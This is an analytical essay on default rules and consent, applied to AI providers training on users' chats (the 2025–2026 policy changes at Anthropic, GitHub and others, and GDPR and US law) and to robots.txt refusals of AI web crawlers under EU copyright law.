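
Willis names four conditions under which a protective default will probably fail: a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the customer, the decision is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Confusion is a surprising condition because it usually makes people keep the default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) explain in *Rethinking Nudge* how it can have the opposite effect. If learning about an option takes a lot of work, some people will opt out without understanding the default they are giving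 up. The effort of getting informed can therefore make a default slippery, whereas a long opt-out form or a notary's fee makes it sticky.

People can also abandon a default without a firm pushing them to. Some pension plans raise each employee's contribution every year unless she objects. An early estimate, based mostly on who had objected before the first increase was due, was that 85% of employees accepted this. When Choi and colleagues looked at what happened on the dates of the increases in 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In plans run by the fund manager Vanguard, around 60% accepted, perhaps because employees there noticed the dates less. An employee can forget a steady deduction, but each increase lowers her take-home pay further and gives her a new reason to object.

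People are likely to abandon a default if keeping it repeatedly inconveniences them, or if a company that wants them to change it controls how they do so. Neither is true of the training switch on a consumer chatbot today. Users notice no inconvenience from the default, and the provider is happy for them to leave it alone, so it is likely to stick. If a law reversed the default, all four of Willis's conditions would probably hold, because providers want the data, reach their users on screen every day, and would be asking about something that few people understand or have settled views on. An agent's permission prompts interrupt the user every time, so people may abandon them even if the provider would prefer that they keep them.

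### Who writes the question

Choices about online tracking resemble the choice about AI training more closely than pension choices do. They also show that people can try to leave a default and fail. Willis describes a Carnegie Mellon study of well-educated internet users who worried about privacy and tried out tools for blocking tracking. None of them managed to opt out as far as they wanted, and most believed that they had succeeded. In one browser, people switched "Tracking Protection" from disabled to enabled and stopped there, but the feature blocked nothing until they also made a list of sites. A company that counted only successful opt-outs would have wrongly recorded all these people as satisfied with the default.

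European Union law makes refusal the default for most tracking cookies, the small files that let companies follow a person between websites. A site must ask for consent before using them, but it designs the consent banner itself. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested common banner designs on 40 people for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Utz, Degeling and colleagues ran larger trials for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to tracking by outside companies if sites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately.

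That last figure does not measure how many people object, because most visitors want to read the page and will do whatever removes the banner. Similarly, the 98% in the organ donation chart does not measure how many people wish to donate. The experiments do show that a site can move its consent rate by tens of points without telling visitors anything new, so a high rate is weak evidence that visitors wanted tracking.

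Since April 2021, Apple has required any iPhone app that wants to track its user across other companies' apps and websites to show a prompt with two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Apple wrote the button text, and an app can show the prompt only once. Counts by analytics firms differ, but most found that a majority of users refused. The earlier system allowed tracking unless the user found a setting to turn it off, and most people left it on. The default, the wording and the publicity all changed together, so the difference can't be attributed to the default alone. Apple also had an interest in the outcome because it sells advertising itself, and the word "track" has negative connotations. But app developers, who wanted users to agree, could not hide the option to refuse or ask repeatedly, which are the two most effective ways to get agreement on consent banners and overdrafts.

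This suggests checking who wrote the question on an AI provider's choice screen, and whether a refusal lasts as long as an agreement, before drawing conclusions from the share of users who agreed.

### Making the exit easier or harder

Ayres's work on altering rules, which govern how people can change a default, provides the theory for this. He starts from the principle that leaving a default should be as easy as possible, so that people who want another term can get it, and gives two reasons to depart from it.

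The first is that an easy way out of a default also lets people leave it by mistake, particularly those who didn't write the contract. So the law might require clear wording, or make the parties state their reasons so that they think about the choice. It might also require something like a password. Ayres describes a Thai restaurant that wouldn't bring him very spicy food however firmly he asked in English. He had better luck asking for "phet maak", Thai for "very spicy". A diner who knows the phrase probably knows how spicy the food will be. Software can do something similar by making a user type a folder's name before deleting it.

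Ayres also describes a "train-and-test" rule, which explains the consequence and then checks that the person has understood it. A chatbot provider could test users on whether its staff may read the chats of someone who agrees to training, and accept a yes only from those who answer correctly. In the units of the earlier example, suppose that 1,000 users are about to agree, each loses 0.5 by taking the test, and anyone who agrees by mistake loses 5. The total loss from testing is 500, so the test is worthwhile if it stops more than 100 mistaken agreements. DuckDuckGo found that about half of Americans don't know or aren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations, so 100 in 1,000 seems an easy threshold to meet.

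The same test would make little sense for a user who wants to turn training off, because she can easily turn it back on tomorrow. If she leaves it on, nobody can easily remove her chats from a model trained on them. Leaving a default should be harder when a mistake would be serious and permanent, so turning training on and turning it off can deserve different rules. The law could also make the tested question the only valid way to agree, so that pressing the thumbs-up button under an answer would no longer send a conversation to training.

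Ayres's second reason is harm, either to outsiders or to the person leaving the default. Where the harm is too small to justify a mandatory rule, the law can make the default hard enough to leave that some people are stopped but determined people are not. He calls such a rule "quasi-mandatory". It might suit an agent's power to send messages in its user's name, since the recipients had no say. The law can also penalise a party for using a disfavoured method of leaving the default, which would give a provider a reason to avoid, for example, a consent screen with the answer already filled in.

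Willis doubts that altering rules can protect a default from a determined company. The rules she considers include a waiting period, an independent intermediary, and a ban on treating customers who keep the default differently from the rest. Each leaves the firm other ways to influence customers, so regulators would also have to control how firms present the choice, and American protections for commercial speech limit how far they can go. Altering rules strong enough to withstand the firm's influence would restrict people nearly as much as a mandatory rule. She concludes that a protective default needs substantive regulation behind it when a company has both the motive and the means to move people out of it. Apple's prompt suggests one exception, since a company that controls the device can dictate the question to the companies that want users to agree. No one has that control over an AI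 provider that asks its own users in its own app.

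## Is a user's silence consent to training on their chats?

Companies that run large consumer chatbots usually train on a user's conversations unless the user changes the settings. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their answers. Business customers' conversations are mostly excluded by default, perhaps because these customers have more at stake or more bargaining power.

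European and American law differ on whether a silent user has consented. The answer also depends on what silent users know and want, and providers have published very little about that.

### The defaults in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each describe their own settings for training on chats, Anthropic in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Martisiute (2026) found in *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* that the training setting for Google's Gemini is on by default. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reports that Google does not train on Gemini data from business-managed accounts unless someone changes the default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) covers Copilot, its programming assistant.

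| Product | Personal accounts | How a user refuses | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or send a request through the privacy portal | Training off |
| Claude | Training on unless the user switches it off | Turn off "Help improve our AI models" | Outside the consumer training terms |
| Gemini | Training on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Training off |
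| GitHub Copilot | Training on for Free, Pro and Pro+ | Opt out in the privacy settings | Outside the training terms |

Refusing training is more inconvenient in some products than in others. According to Google, a Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity also loses the connection to Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps, Photos and Spotify, so someone who leaves the setting on may only want the assistant to read her calendar. Before OpenAI added a switch, users who wanted to refuse training and keep their chat history had to file a request on the privacy portal, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*.

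Google trains on audio, and on video and shared screens from Gemini's live mode, only if the user opts in, presumably because people would mind more about recordings. So a provider can use both opt-in and opt-out defaults in one product.

Some of the rules companies write are mandatory for users, because they let the company use chats whatever the user chooses. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that if the company's safety software flags a conversation, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive work, even when the user has turned training off, and says it does so to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. When Keep Activity is off, Google still uses chats to answer the user and to protect its services and the public, sometimes with help from human reviewers.

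A user can also refuse training for individual conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on "temporary" chats, and Anthropic doesn't train on "incognito" ones. But if the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and her general setting applies to it.

### What a careful reader could learn

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined how much six chatbot companies disclose in their privacy policies. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The team read each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the more specific policies and help pages it linked to, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what new users were shown. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories based mostly on California's privacy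 law, and a second researcher checked each person's coding.

The finding that all six companies trained on chats by default is partly inferred. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the finding for Amazon is based on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six seemed to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in. Only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

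The most important finding for consent is that, in nearly every case, the main policy left out practices that the researchers found in secondary documents. They needed six documents to work out what OpenAI did. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents. Even a user who carefully read the privacy policy at sign-up might therefore not have known what she was accepting.

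The study is stronger evidence of what companies disclose about training than of what they actually do. Policies often state only that a company "may" use data, and the researchers counted this as use unless the company ruled it out. The paper is also inconsistent about Google, since its text reports no clear way to opt out but its summary table lists one. King and colleagues recommend that the law require an opt-in. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues only that users should always be able to opt out.

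### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed, except in special cases such as conversations that its safety software flagged. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) announced a new rule for the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms. A smaller switch below the button allowed training and was already set to "on".

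Existing users could put off the decision until 8 October, a deadline Anthropic had extended from 28 September, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic asked new users to choose when they signed up.

The old rule was an opt-in. The new one is an opt-out with a compulsory notice. It resembles a forced choice because users had to get past the screen to keep using Claude, but the switch was preset to allow training, so a user who pressed "Accept" without noticing it had allowed training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, also calls it an opt-out.

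The compulsory notice is better than a switch hidden in a menu because it gave every active user at least one chance to see the question. The change covered only new or resumed chats, so people who had stopped using Claude contributed no data.

Anthropic may train on an entire resumed conversation, not just the new messages. A user who added one line to a chat from the previous spring therefore presumably made all of it available, even though she had written most of it while Anthropic was promising not to train without her agreement.

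The switch also determined how long Anthropic keeps a user's data, which is five years for users who allow training and 30 days for everyone else. Users who were happy to help improve the model but didn't want their chats stored for five years had no way to choose that.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

GitHub's change was a more ordinary opt-out. Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* reports that GitHub had previously said it would not train on data from any Copilot plan. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual plans unless the user opted out. It treated programmers who missed the announcement and kept using Copilot as having agreed.

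GitHub kept users out of training if they had already opted out of letting it collect this data for product improvement. Anthropic had no such opt-outs to honor, because users had never needed to opt out under its old rule.

The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that the data includes prompts, Copilot's suggestions, code snippets, file names and project structure. GitHub may share it with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside providers of AI models. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private projects, but it may train on snippets that Copilot processes while someone works on those projects. A freelancer with a personal account may therefore be deciding whether GitHub can train on code from a client who has never seen the setting.

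GitHub exempts students and teachers who get the Pro plan free from training on their data, but not paying Pro subscribers, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. So at GitHub, at least, users are not simply giving training data in return for a free account.

### European law can do without consent

Silence is not consent under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative act, and it must be informed, specific and freely given. The regulation's preamble expressly excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes.

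The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in *Planet49* (2019). The entry page for a German company's online lottery had a pre-ticked box that allowed advertising cookies. Entrants could untick it before pressing the button to take part. The court held that pressing the button was not consent to the cookies, because no one could tell whether an entrant who left the box ticked had agreed to them or had never read the text beside it. Anthropic's pop-up worked in much the same way, with a switch instead of a tick box. If Anthropic had needed its European users' consent, that screen would probably not have obtained it.

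But consent is only one of six grounds on which a company can lawfully use personal data. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Those people can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The Stanford researchers found that every developer whose policies mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interests. Anthropic's stated interest, which Wheeler quotes, was to ensure that AI "has a positive impact on society".

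This ground allows an opt-out, where a rule based on consent would require an opt-in. The provider argues that it may use users' data without their agreement as long as they can object, so it doesn't have to pretend that silent users agreed.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered that argument and refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In a summary review, without a full trial, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would have worked as well, and that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's. It gave weight to the posts already being public. Meta had also told users about its plans, and they could object or make their posts private.

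The case is a poor guide to chatbots because a chat is not public. A man who describes a rash to a chatbot hasn't published it, and he may have told nobody else. His description is also health data, and under the GDPR a legitimate interest is not enough to justify using it. The company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent, and it can't know in advance which users will mention their health.

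A provider could reply that its users deal with it directly and can refuse with one switch, whereas people who appear in someone else's Facebook post may never learn of it. The provider's users do have a better opportunity to object, but only if they know about the switch, and many of the German users in noyb's survey had not heard of Meta's plans.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle part of this question with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the individual's interests outweigh theirs. People would get an unconditional right to object, so they would not need a reason and the company could not refuse. The package would also create an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's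 efforts to keep it out.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the amendments before they take effect. If adopted in that form, they would make the opt-out an explicit part of European law on AI training. A user's refusal would have more legal force than it does now, but a provider could also rely on other users' silence with less legal risk.

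### American law looks at notice

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy law, which the Stanford study describes as the strongest state law, gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data and to stop companies from selling it. It doesn't prohibit companies from collecting the data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned companies about loosening their data practices, for example by starting to train AI on customers' data, and disclosing this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. The FTC took a similar position in 2004, when it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. According to the FTC, the company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented out data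 it had collected under the old promise.

Anthropic and GitHub both announced their changes in advance and applied them to new activity, so neither did quite what the FTC warned against. Anthropic came closest because its change also covers resumed chats, which can include text from before the change. A company that changed only a secondary policy, without emailing anyone, would be at greater risk.

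The FTC has required three companies to delete both the personal data they had used for training and the algorithms they built with it. But when *User Privacy and Large Language Models* appeared in 2025, the agency had not yet taken action over privacy against a large developer of language models.

American contract law also starts from the rule that silence is not acceptance, but it allows exceptions. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, includes one for a person who takes the benefit of a service that she could have rejected, if she had reason to know that the other side expected payment. A provider might argue by analogy that users accept training in return for the chatbot. The argument is weakest for subscribers, who already pay for the service, and for people who had no reason to know about training.

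Courts have refused to enforce terms that people had no reasonable chance to see. In *Specht v Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program from a page that showed the licence terms only if they scrolled past the download button. The court held that they had not agreed to those terms. In *Douglas v Talk America* (2007), a telephone company changed its contract by posting a new version on its website. A customer kept using the service without knowing about the change, and the court held that he had no duty to check the site for changes.

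Under these cases, a court may treat continued use as assent if a reasonable person would have noticed the new terms, even if the user never read them. An American who ignores a clear notice about training may therefore have agreed to it by contract, while a European who ignores the same notice has not consented. The provider may still have another lawful ground for using the European's chats.

### What a provider can infer from silence

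No large chatbot provider appears to publish the share of its users who have turned training off. That figure would be useful, but it could not show by itself whether the remaining users agree to training.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that trains on their chats by default, and 700 of them object. Half of the objectors know they can opt out, and half of those get around to doing it. Then 175 people opt out, and 825 leave training on. Of those 825, 525 (64%) object to it.

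Now suppose that only 200 people object, but nearly all of them know about the switch, and 175 use it. The provider again records an opt-out rate of 17.5%, but only 25 of the 825 silent users object, or about 3%. Silence is good evidence of agreement here, whereas a silent user in the first case is more likely to object than not.

DuckDuckGo's survey found low awareness of training, which points towards the first case, and even people who know that chatbots train on conversations may not know where to find the switch. But the share of users who object strongly enough to act is uncertain and may be well below 70%.

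Providers can make users aware of how their chats are handled when they want to. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a message that appeared when its writer opened Gemini: "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI." The message also explained how to stop this for future chats. The writer already assumed AI chats weren't entirely private but still found the warning unusually explicit. If a user reads a notice like that and leaves the setting on, her silence is much stronger evidence of consent than that of someone who never saw one.

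Anthropic probably has some of the most informative figures on users' choices, because every active user had to click through its training screen in 2025. Even those figures would partly reflect the switch being preset to on, just as consent rates on cookie banners depend on where a site puts the reject button. A better test would be to take a random sample of users who left training on and ask them whether they knew about it and whether they wanted it.

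### What an opt-out reaches

Anthropic says that when a user turns training off, it stops using her new and stored chats in future training runs. It does not remove her data from runs that have already started or from models it has already trained.

Suppose a woman asks Claude about her divorce in March, in April Anthropic starts a training run that includes the chat, and in May she opts out. Anthropic still uses her chat in the April run but leaves it out of a run that starts in June. She can also delete the chat, and Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations for future training. OpenAI promises only to leave new conversations out of training, so under its rule the March chat might still be used in June.

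Removing a conversation from a finished model is difficult because the model doesn't store it as a separate record, and the numbers the conversation changed also reflect many other examples. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the chat, which no provider is likely to do for one person. The Stanford researchers note that isolating the effect of any one item of training data is practically impossible. This makes the risk to a particular user hard to estimate, though they cite research suggesting it is above zero.

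Real consent has a similar limit. Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawing it does not affect whether the company's earlier use of her data was lawful. So an opt-in would not let people take back what a model has learned either. Its advantage is that the company asks users before it trains on their chats, which is the step that cannot be reversed.

Long storage makes an early decision more valuable. If a provider keeps chats for five years and starts a training run every six months, each chat could enter ten runs. Under Anthropic's rule, a user who opts out after one year keeps the chat out of the last eight, but the first two models have already been trained on it.

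### Can users check that a refusal held?

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users reported that they had turned training off and later found it on again. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), published by The AI Downside, a website critical of AI, collected their accounts from the programmers' forum Hacker News. One user had carefully noted when they changed the setting. Another found it back on after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

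An OpenAI employee answered in the thread that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but didn't explain the reports. In a related complaint, the developer Edoardo Contente had argued that having separate opt-outs in the app and on the privacy portal made it look as if using only one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said the company respects a refusal made in either place. OpenAI's documentation confirms that one is enough.

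The reports are too few and too inconsistent to show that OpenAI overrides refusals, and there is no evidence that it meant to. Some users may have misremembered their setting or looked at a different one. For example, if a user refuses while signed out, ChatGPT saves the choice only in that browser. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate control for training on the user's wider working environment, which the ChatGPT switch doesn't change. A software fault may also have turned the switch back on, in which case OpenAI would have been treating an explicit refusal as if the user had made no choice. Showing users a dated history of changes to the setting would easily settle most of these disputes.

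Users have even more difficulty finding out whether a model learned from their chats. OpenAI announced a result about non-sofic groups, the speciality of the mathematician Andreas Thom. It acknowledged that the result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun. Thom and his colleagues had also discussed unpublished ideas with ChatGPT, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. Thom asked OpenAI's researchers whether those chats could have been in the training data, and says that they addressed only direct access to his conversations.

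OpenAI had earlier said that its researchers and agents did not see other mathematicians' work before it became public. But it could not fully rule out that de-identified data from people's use of its products had helped improve its models. This does not show that Thom's chats contributed to the result. His complaint still exposes a weakness: de-identification can remove a mathematician's name from a proof idea but leaves the idea, so it may satisfy users who worry about privacy without addressing a researcher's concern about credit.

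European law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dehaye (2026), in *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?*, urges mathematicians to request their data from the providers of the AI systems they work with and to analyse the answers together. Dehaye has used the same method to help Uber drivers investigate how the company's algorithms set their pay. A request could show which chats an AI provider has kept, and perhaps when a setting changed, but it is much less likely to show what a model learned from those chats.

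## Who refuses AI training on the web, and does the refusal bind?

A chatbot user has an account with the provider and a setting to change, but a photographer whose pictures appear on a public website usually has neither, so the law has to supply both a default and a way to refuse it. In the European Union, the default is permission. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns. Article 4(3) excludes works whose rightholders have expressly refused in an appropriate manner, such as by "machine-readable means" for online content. Research organisations have a separate permission under Article 3, which rightholders can't refuse.

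Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and complying with these refusals. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The Act lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026.

The directive makes consent unnecessary unless the author objects, much as "legitimate interests" can for chats. It doesn't treat silence as consent. But a right to object has little effect if few people use it, or if the companies collecting the data don't recognise the objection.

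### What a refusal looks like

Most refusals are lines in a site's robots.txt file. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, an owner writes:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line of the robots.txt entry names the crawler, and the second disallows the whole site. The owner can also disallow a single folder, or everything except one folder. Refusing other companies takes more entries, such as ClaudeBot for Anthropic and Google-Extended for Google, as KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) explains.

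In this traditional form, the file can name crawlers and folders but not purposes, so the owner has to know what each crawler is for and add new ones to the file as companies launch them. The file also can't state a price or a condition. A refusal applies to a web address, not a work, so an essay that appears on ten websites needs ten refusals, probably from ten different people.

Many refusals have gaps as a result. Lawenda's survey of five national webs, described in the next part, found that between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) of the sites that refuse crawlers by name list only one company's crawlers. Between 18% (Hungary) and 53% (Poland) also refuse Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the data for training language models. A site that refuses OpenAI's crawler but admits Common Crawl's may still end up in a training set.

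Newer formats let a site state which use it refuses. The TDM Reservation Protocol was designed for text and data mining, but it is the main form used in at most 1.73% of refusals in each of the five countries. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt.

The latest proposal comes from Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who submitted it on 30 October 2026 to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes technical standards. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said the same day that they would honour it. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the draft:

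```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A single entry would then refuse training by every participating company, including ones the owner has never heard of, while leaving the press kit available. But Sasson reported on 1 November that none of the three honoured the signal yet. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months", alongside its existing controls. The companies also differ on what the signal covers. The draft is about training, but according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026), Google will also apply the signal to "grounding", in which its Gemini chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question.

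A change of format can cancel old refusals. Microsoft has accepted two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a way to refuse AI use. Rijo reports that sites relying on them will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new signal. In contract law terms, Microsoft is changing the altering rule, which sets how a party can opt out of a default. An owner who refused correctly but misses the change will return to the default.

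An official list of accepted formats would help. The European Commission opened a consultation on such a list in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026.

### Who sets the signal

Lawenda surveyed websites to find out who had written their refusals of AI training. In October 2026, his crawler tried every domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Of these, 45,837 refused AI training. The share of sites refusing ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

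To find out who set each refusal, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with the templates that shop platforms and hosting companies use, and looked for identical files on different sites. A company's default settings produced 78% of the Czech refusals and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, which runs online shops for small merchants. Without its template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

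Shoptet seems to have created these refusals in a single software release. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. The settings page of a trial shop opened in November already had "disallow" selected for AI training, though the merchant could change it.

| Platform or service | If the owner does nothing | Share of its sites that refuse |
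|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | The site refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | The site refuses | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | No refusal | 0.19% |

The lowest refusal rate where refusal is the default is almost thirty times the highest rate where owners must switch it on. The comparison isn't an experiment, because a Polish shopkeeper and a designer with a Squarespace portfolio may want different things. But their wishes would have to differ enormously to produce a gap this large, and the evidence on pensions gives good reason to expect people to keep a default when nobody is pushing them to change it.

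The figures for Shoptet are harder to interpret than those for IdoSell. About 1% of its shops carry a line permitting every use, so few merchants seem to have chosen to let AI developers use their content. Roughly a third have no line at all. Some of these merchants may have cleared the setting, but it is impossible to tell from the files how many did.

The share of refusals that come from platform defaults also depends on which list of domains is used. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its archive, and a list based on the archive misses many of the owners who refuse. Lawenda therefore drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 he could reach, 4.30% refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Platform defaults accounted for three quarters of the Slovak refusals on that list but only 30% in the random sample,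 where files that seemed to belong to individual sites accounted for 47%. The other registries don't publish their domains, so nobody can make the same correction for the Czech figure.

Even among the individual files, 43% looked software-generated. After Lawenda merged files that differed only trivially, between 0.23% and 0.44% of sites still had distinctive ones. So fewer than one site owner in 200 seems to have written a refusal personally.

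Sites on a list of the world's most popular domains refused AI training 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000 refused it. Lawenda also cites a Reuters Institute count in which 48% of leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. The refusals on these webs therefore come largely from big publishers that made their own decision about AI training and small shops whose platform made it for them.

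Lawenda calls the second kind "delegated consent", a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. The term gives platforms too much credit, because people normally need to know about a decision to delegate it.

Lawenda's statistical models support the idea but don't prove it. They exclude the sites of one German hosting company. The Czech refusal rate is 3.24 percentage points higher than the German rate in these models, but the gap shrinks to 0.33 points once they account for each site's platform. However, Lawenda identified the platform from the same file that contains the refusal, and he formed his hypotheses after a first look at the data. He presents the results as associations, not causes.

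He also has no data on what the owners want. A florist who leaves Shoptet's default refusal in place may approve of it, may never have seen it, or may be losing customers who use chatbots to find flower shops. If her platform has no default, she may have chosen not to add a refusal because she wants chatbots to know about her shop. Interviews with a few hundred merchants would reveal more about their wishes than collecting more robots.txt files.

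### Whose refusal is it?

Article 4(3) requires rightholders themselves to "expressly" reserve their rights. It is unsettled whether a platform's default meets that requirement, but a German case has dealt with a related question.

LAION, a German non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. One image was a stock photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION copied in 2021 from the website of an agency that marketed his work. The agency had posted a refusal, but Kneschke himself hadn't. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held in December 2025 that Kneschke could in principle rely on the agency's refusal.

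The ruling only partly helps a shop platform. The agency acted as a licensee under a contract to exploit the photograph, whereas Shoptet has a contract to run a merchant's shop, so it has much less of a role in the merchant's copyrights. The merchant may not own the rights either. For example, if a manufacturer supplied the picture of a kettle, there may be three contracts between the photographer and the person who chose the setting.

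The word "expressly" also poses a problem for platform defaults. In *Planet49*, a visitor who left a ticked box alone had not consented to cookies. By the same reasoning, a merchant who leaves "disallow" selected has not expressly refused anything. An AI developer could use this argument to disregard platform defaults, and could identify them using Lawenda's method of matching templates.

One reply is that the merchant, unlike the visitor in *Planet49*, has hired the company that set the default, and people often let a contractor act for them on matters they don't follow. Another is that a developer that wrongly honours a refusal can collect the page next year, whereas one that wrongly ignores a refusal can't easily remove the page from a finished model. If site owners had the same losses as the chatbot users in the earlier example (5 from unwanted training, 2 from an unwanted refusal), honouring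 a platform's default would be better whenever more than 2 in 7 of them, about 29%, would have refused. But merchants may have less to lose from training than chatbot users, and more to gain from having their information in AI systems, so the threshold could be much higher.

According to Lawenda, a platform can refuse AI training by default and tell owners that it has done so, ask each owner during sign-up, or do nothing. Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers. Asking gives the best evidence of what an owner wants, and the question can be added to those a new merchant already answers about currency and delivery.

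### What counts as machine-readable

Kneschke still lost, and the Hamburg court held that the agency's refusal, written in ordinary prose, was not machine-readable. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* notes that the ruling concerned what was machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph. The court also held that LAION qualified for the research exception, so the claim would have failed even if the agency had used a correctly written robots.txt file.

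Other European courts have ruled differently. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts a Dutch ruling with a Danish one, and Lawenda collects several more.

| Court | Form of refusal | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, 2024 | Prose in an agency's terms | Perhaps (a remark, not the basis of the ruling) |
| Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | A robots.txt file naming only some AI crawlers | No |
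| Budapest Court of Appeal, 2024 | Robots.txt | Yes |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, 2025 | A policy on a public web page | It could |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 2025 | Prose in an agency's terms | No, for copying in 2021 |

The Dutch, Danish and Hungarian cases were not about AI training, so they are only rough guides.

In the first opinion on generative AI at the EU's highest court, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar leaned towards accepting more forms of refusal. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, had sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles, and Szpunar advised the court on the case on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) reports his view that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he accepted robots.txt and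 Google-Extended as valid ways to refuse, and thought a clause in a site's terms might also be valid if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

That condition is much easier to meet than it was in 2021. Language models now read terms of service well, and Lawenda used one to check whether written statements were refusals. A developer that sells contract-summarising software will have trouble arguing that it can't read a site's terms. It could still argue that checking every site's terms is slow and that vague clauses are hard to interpret.

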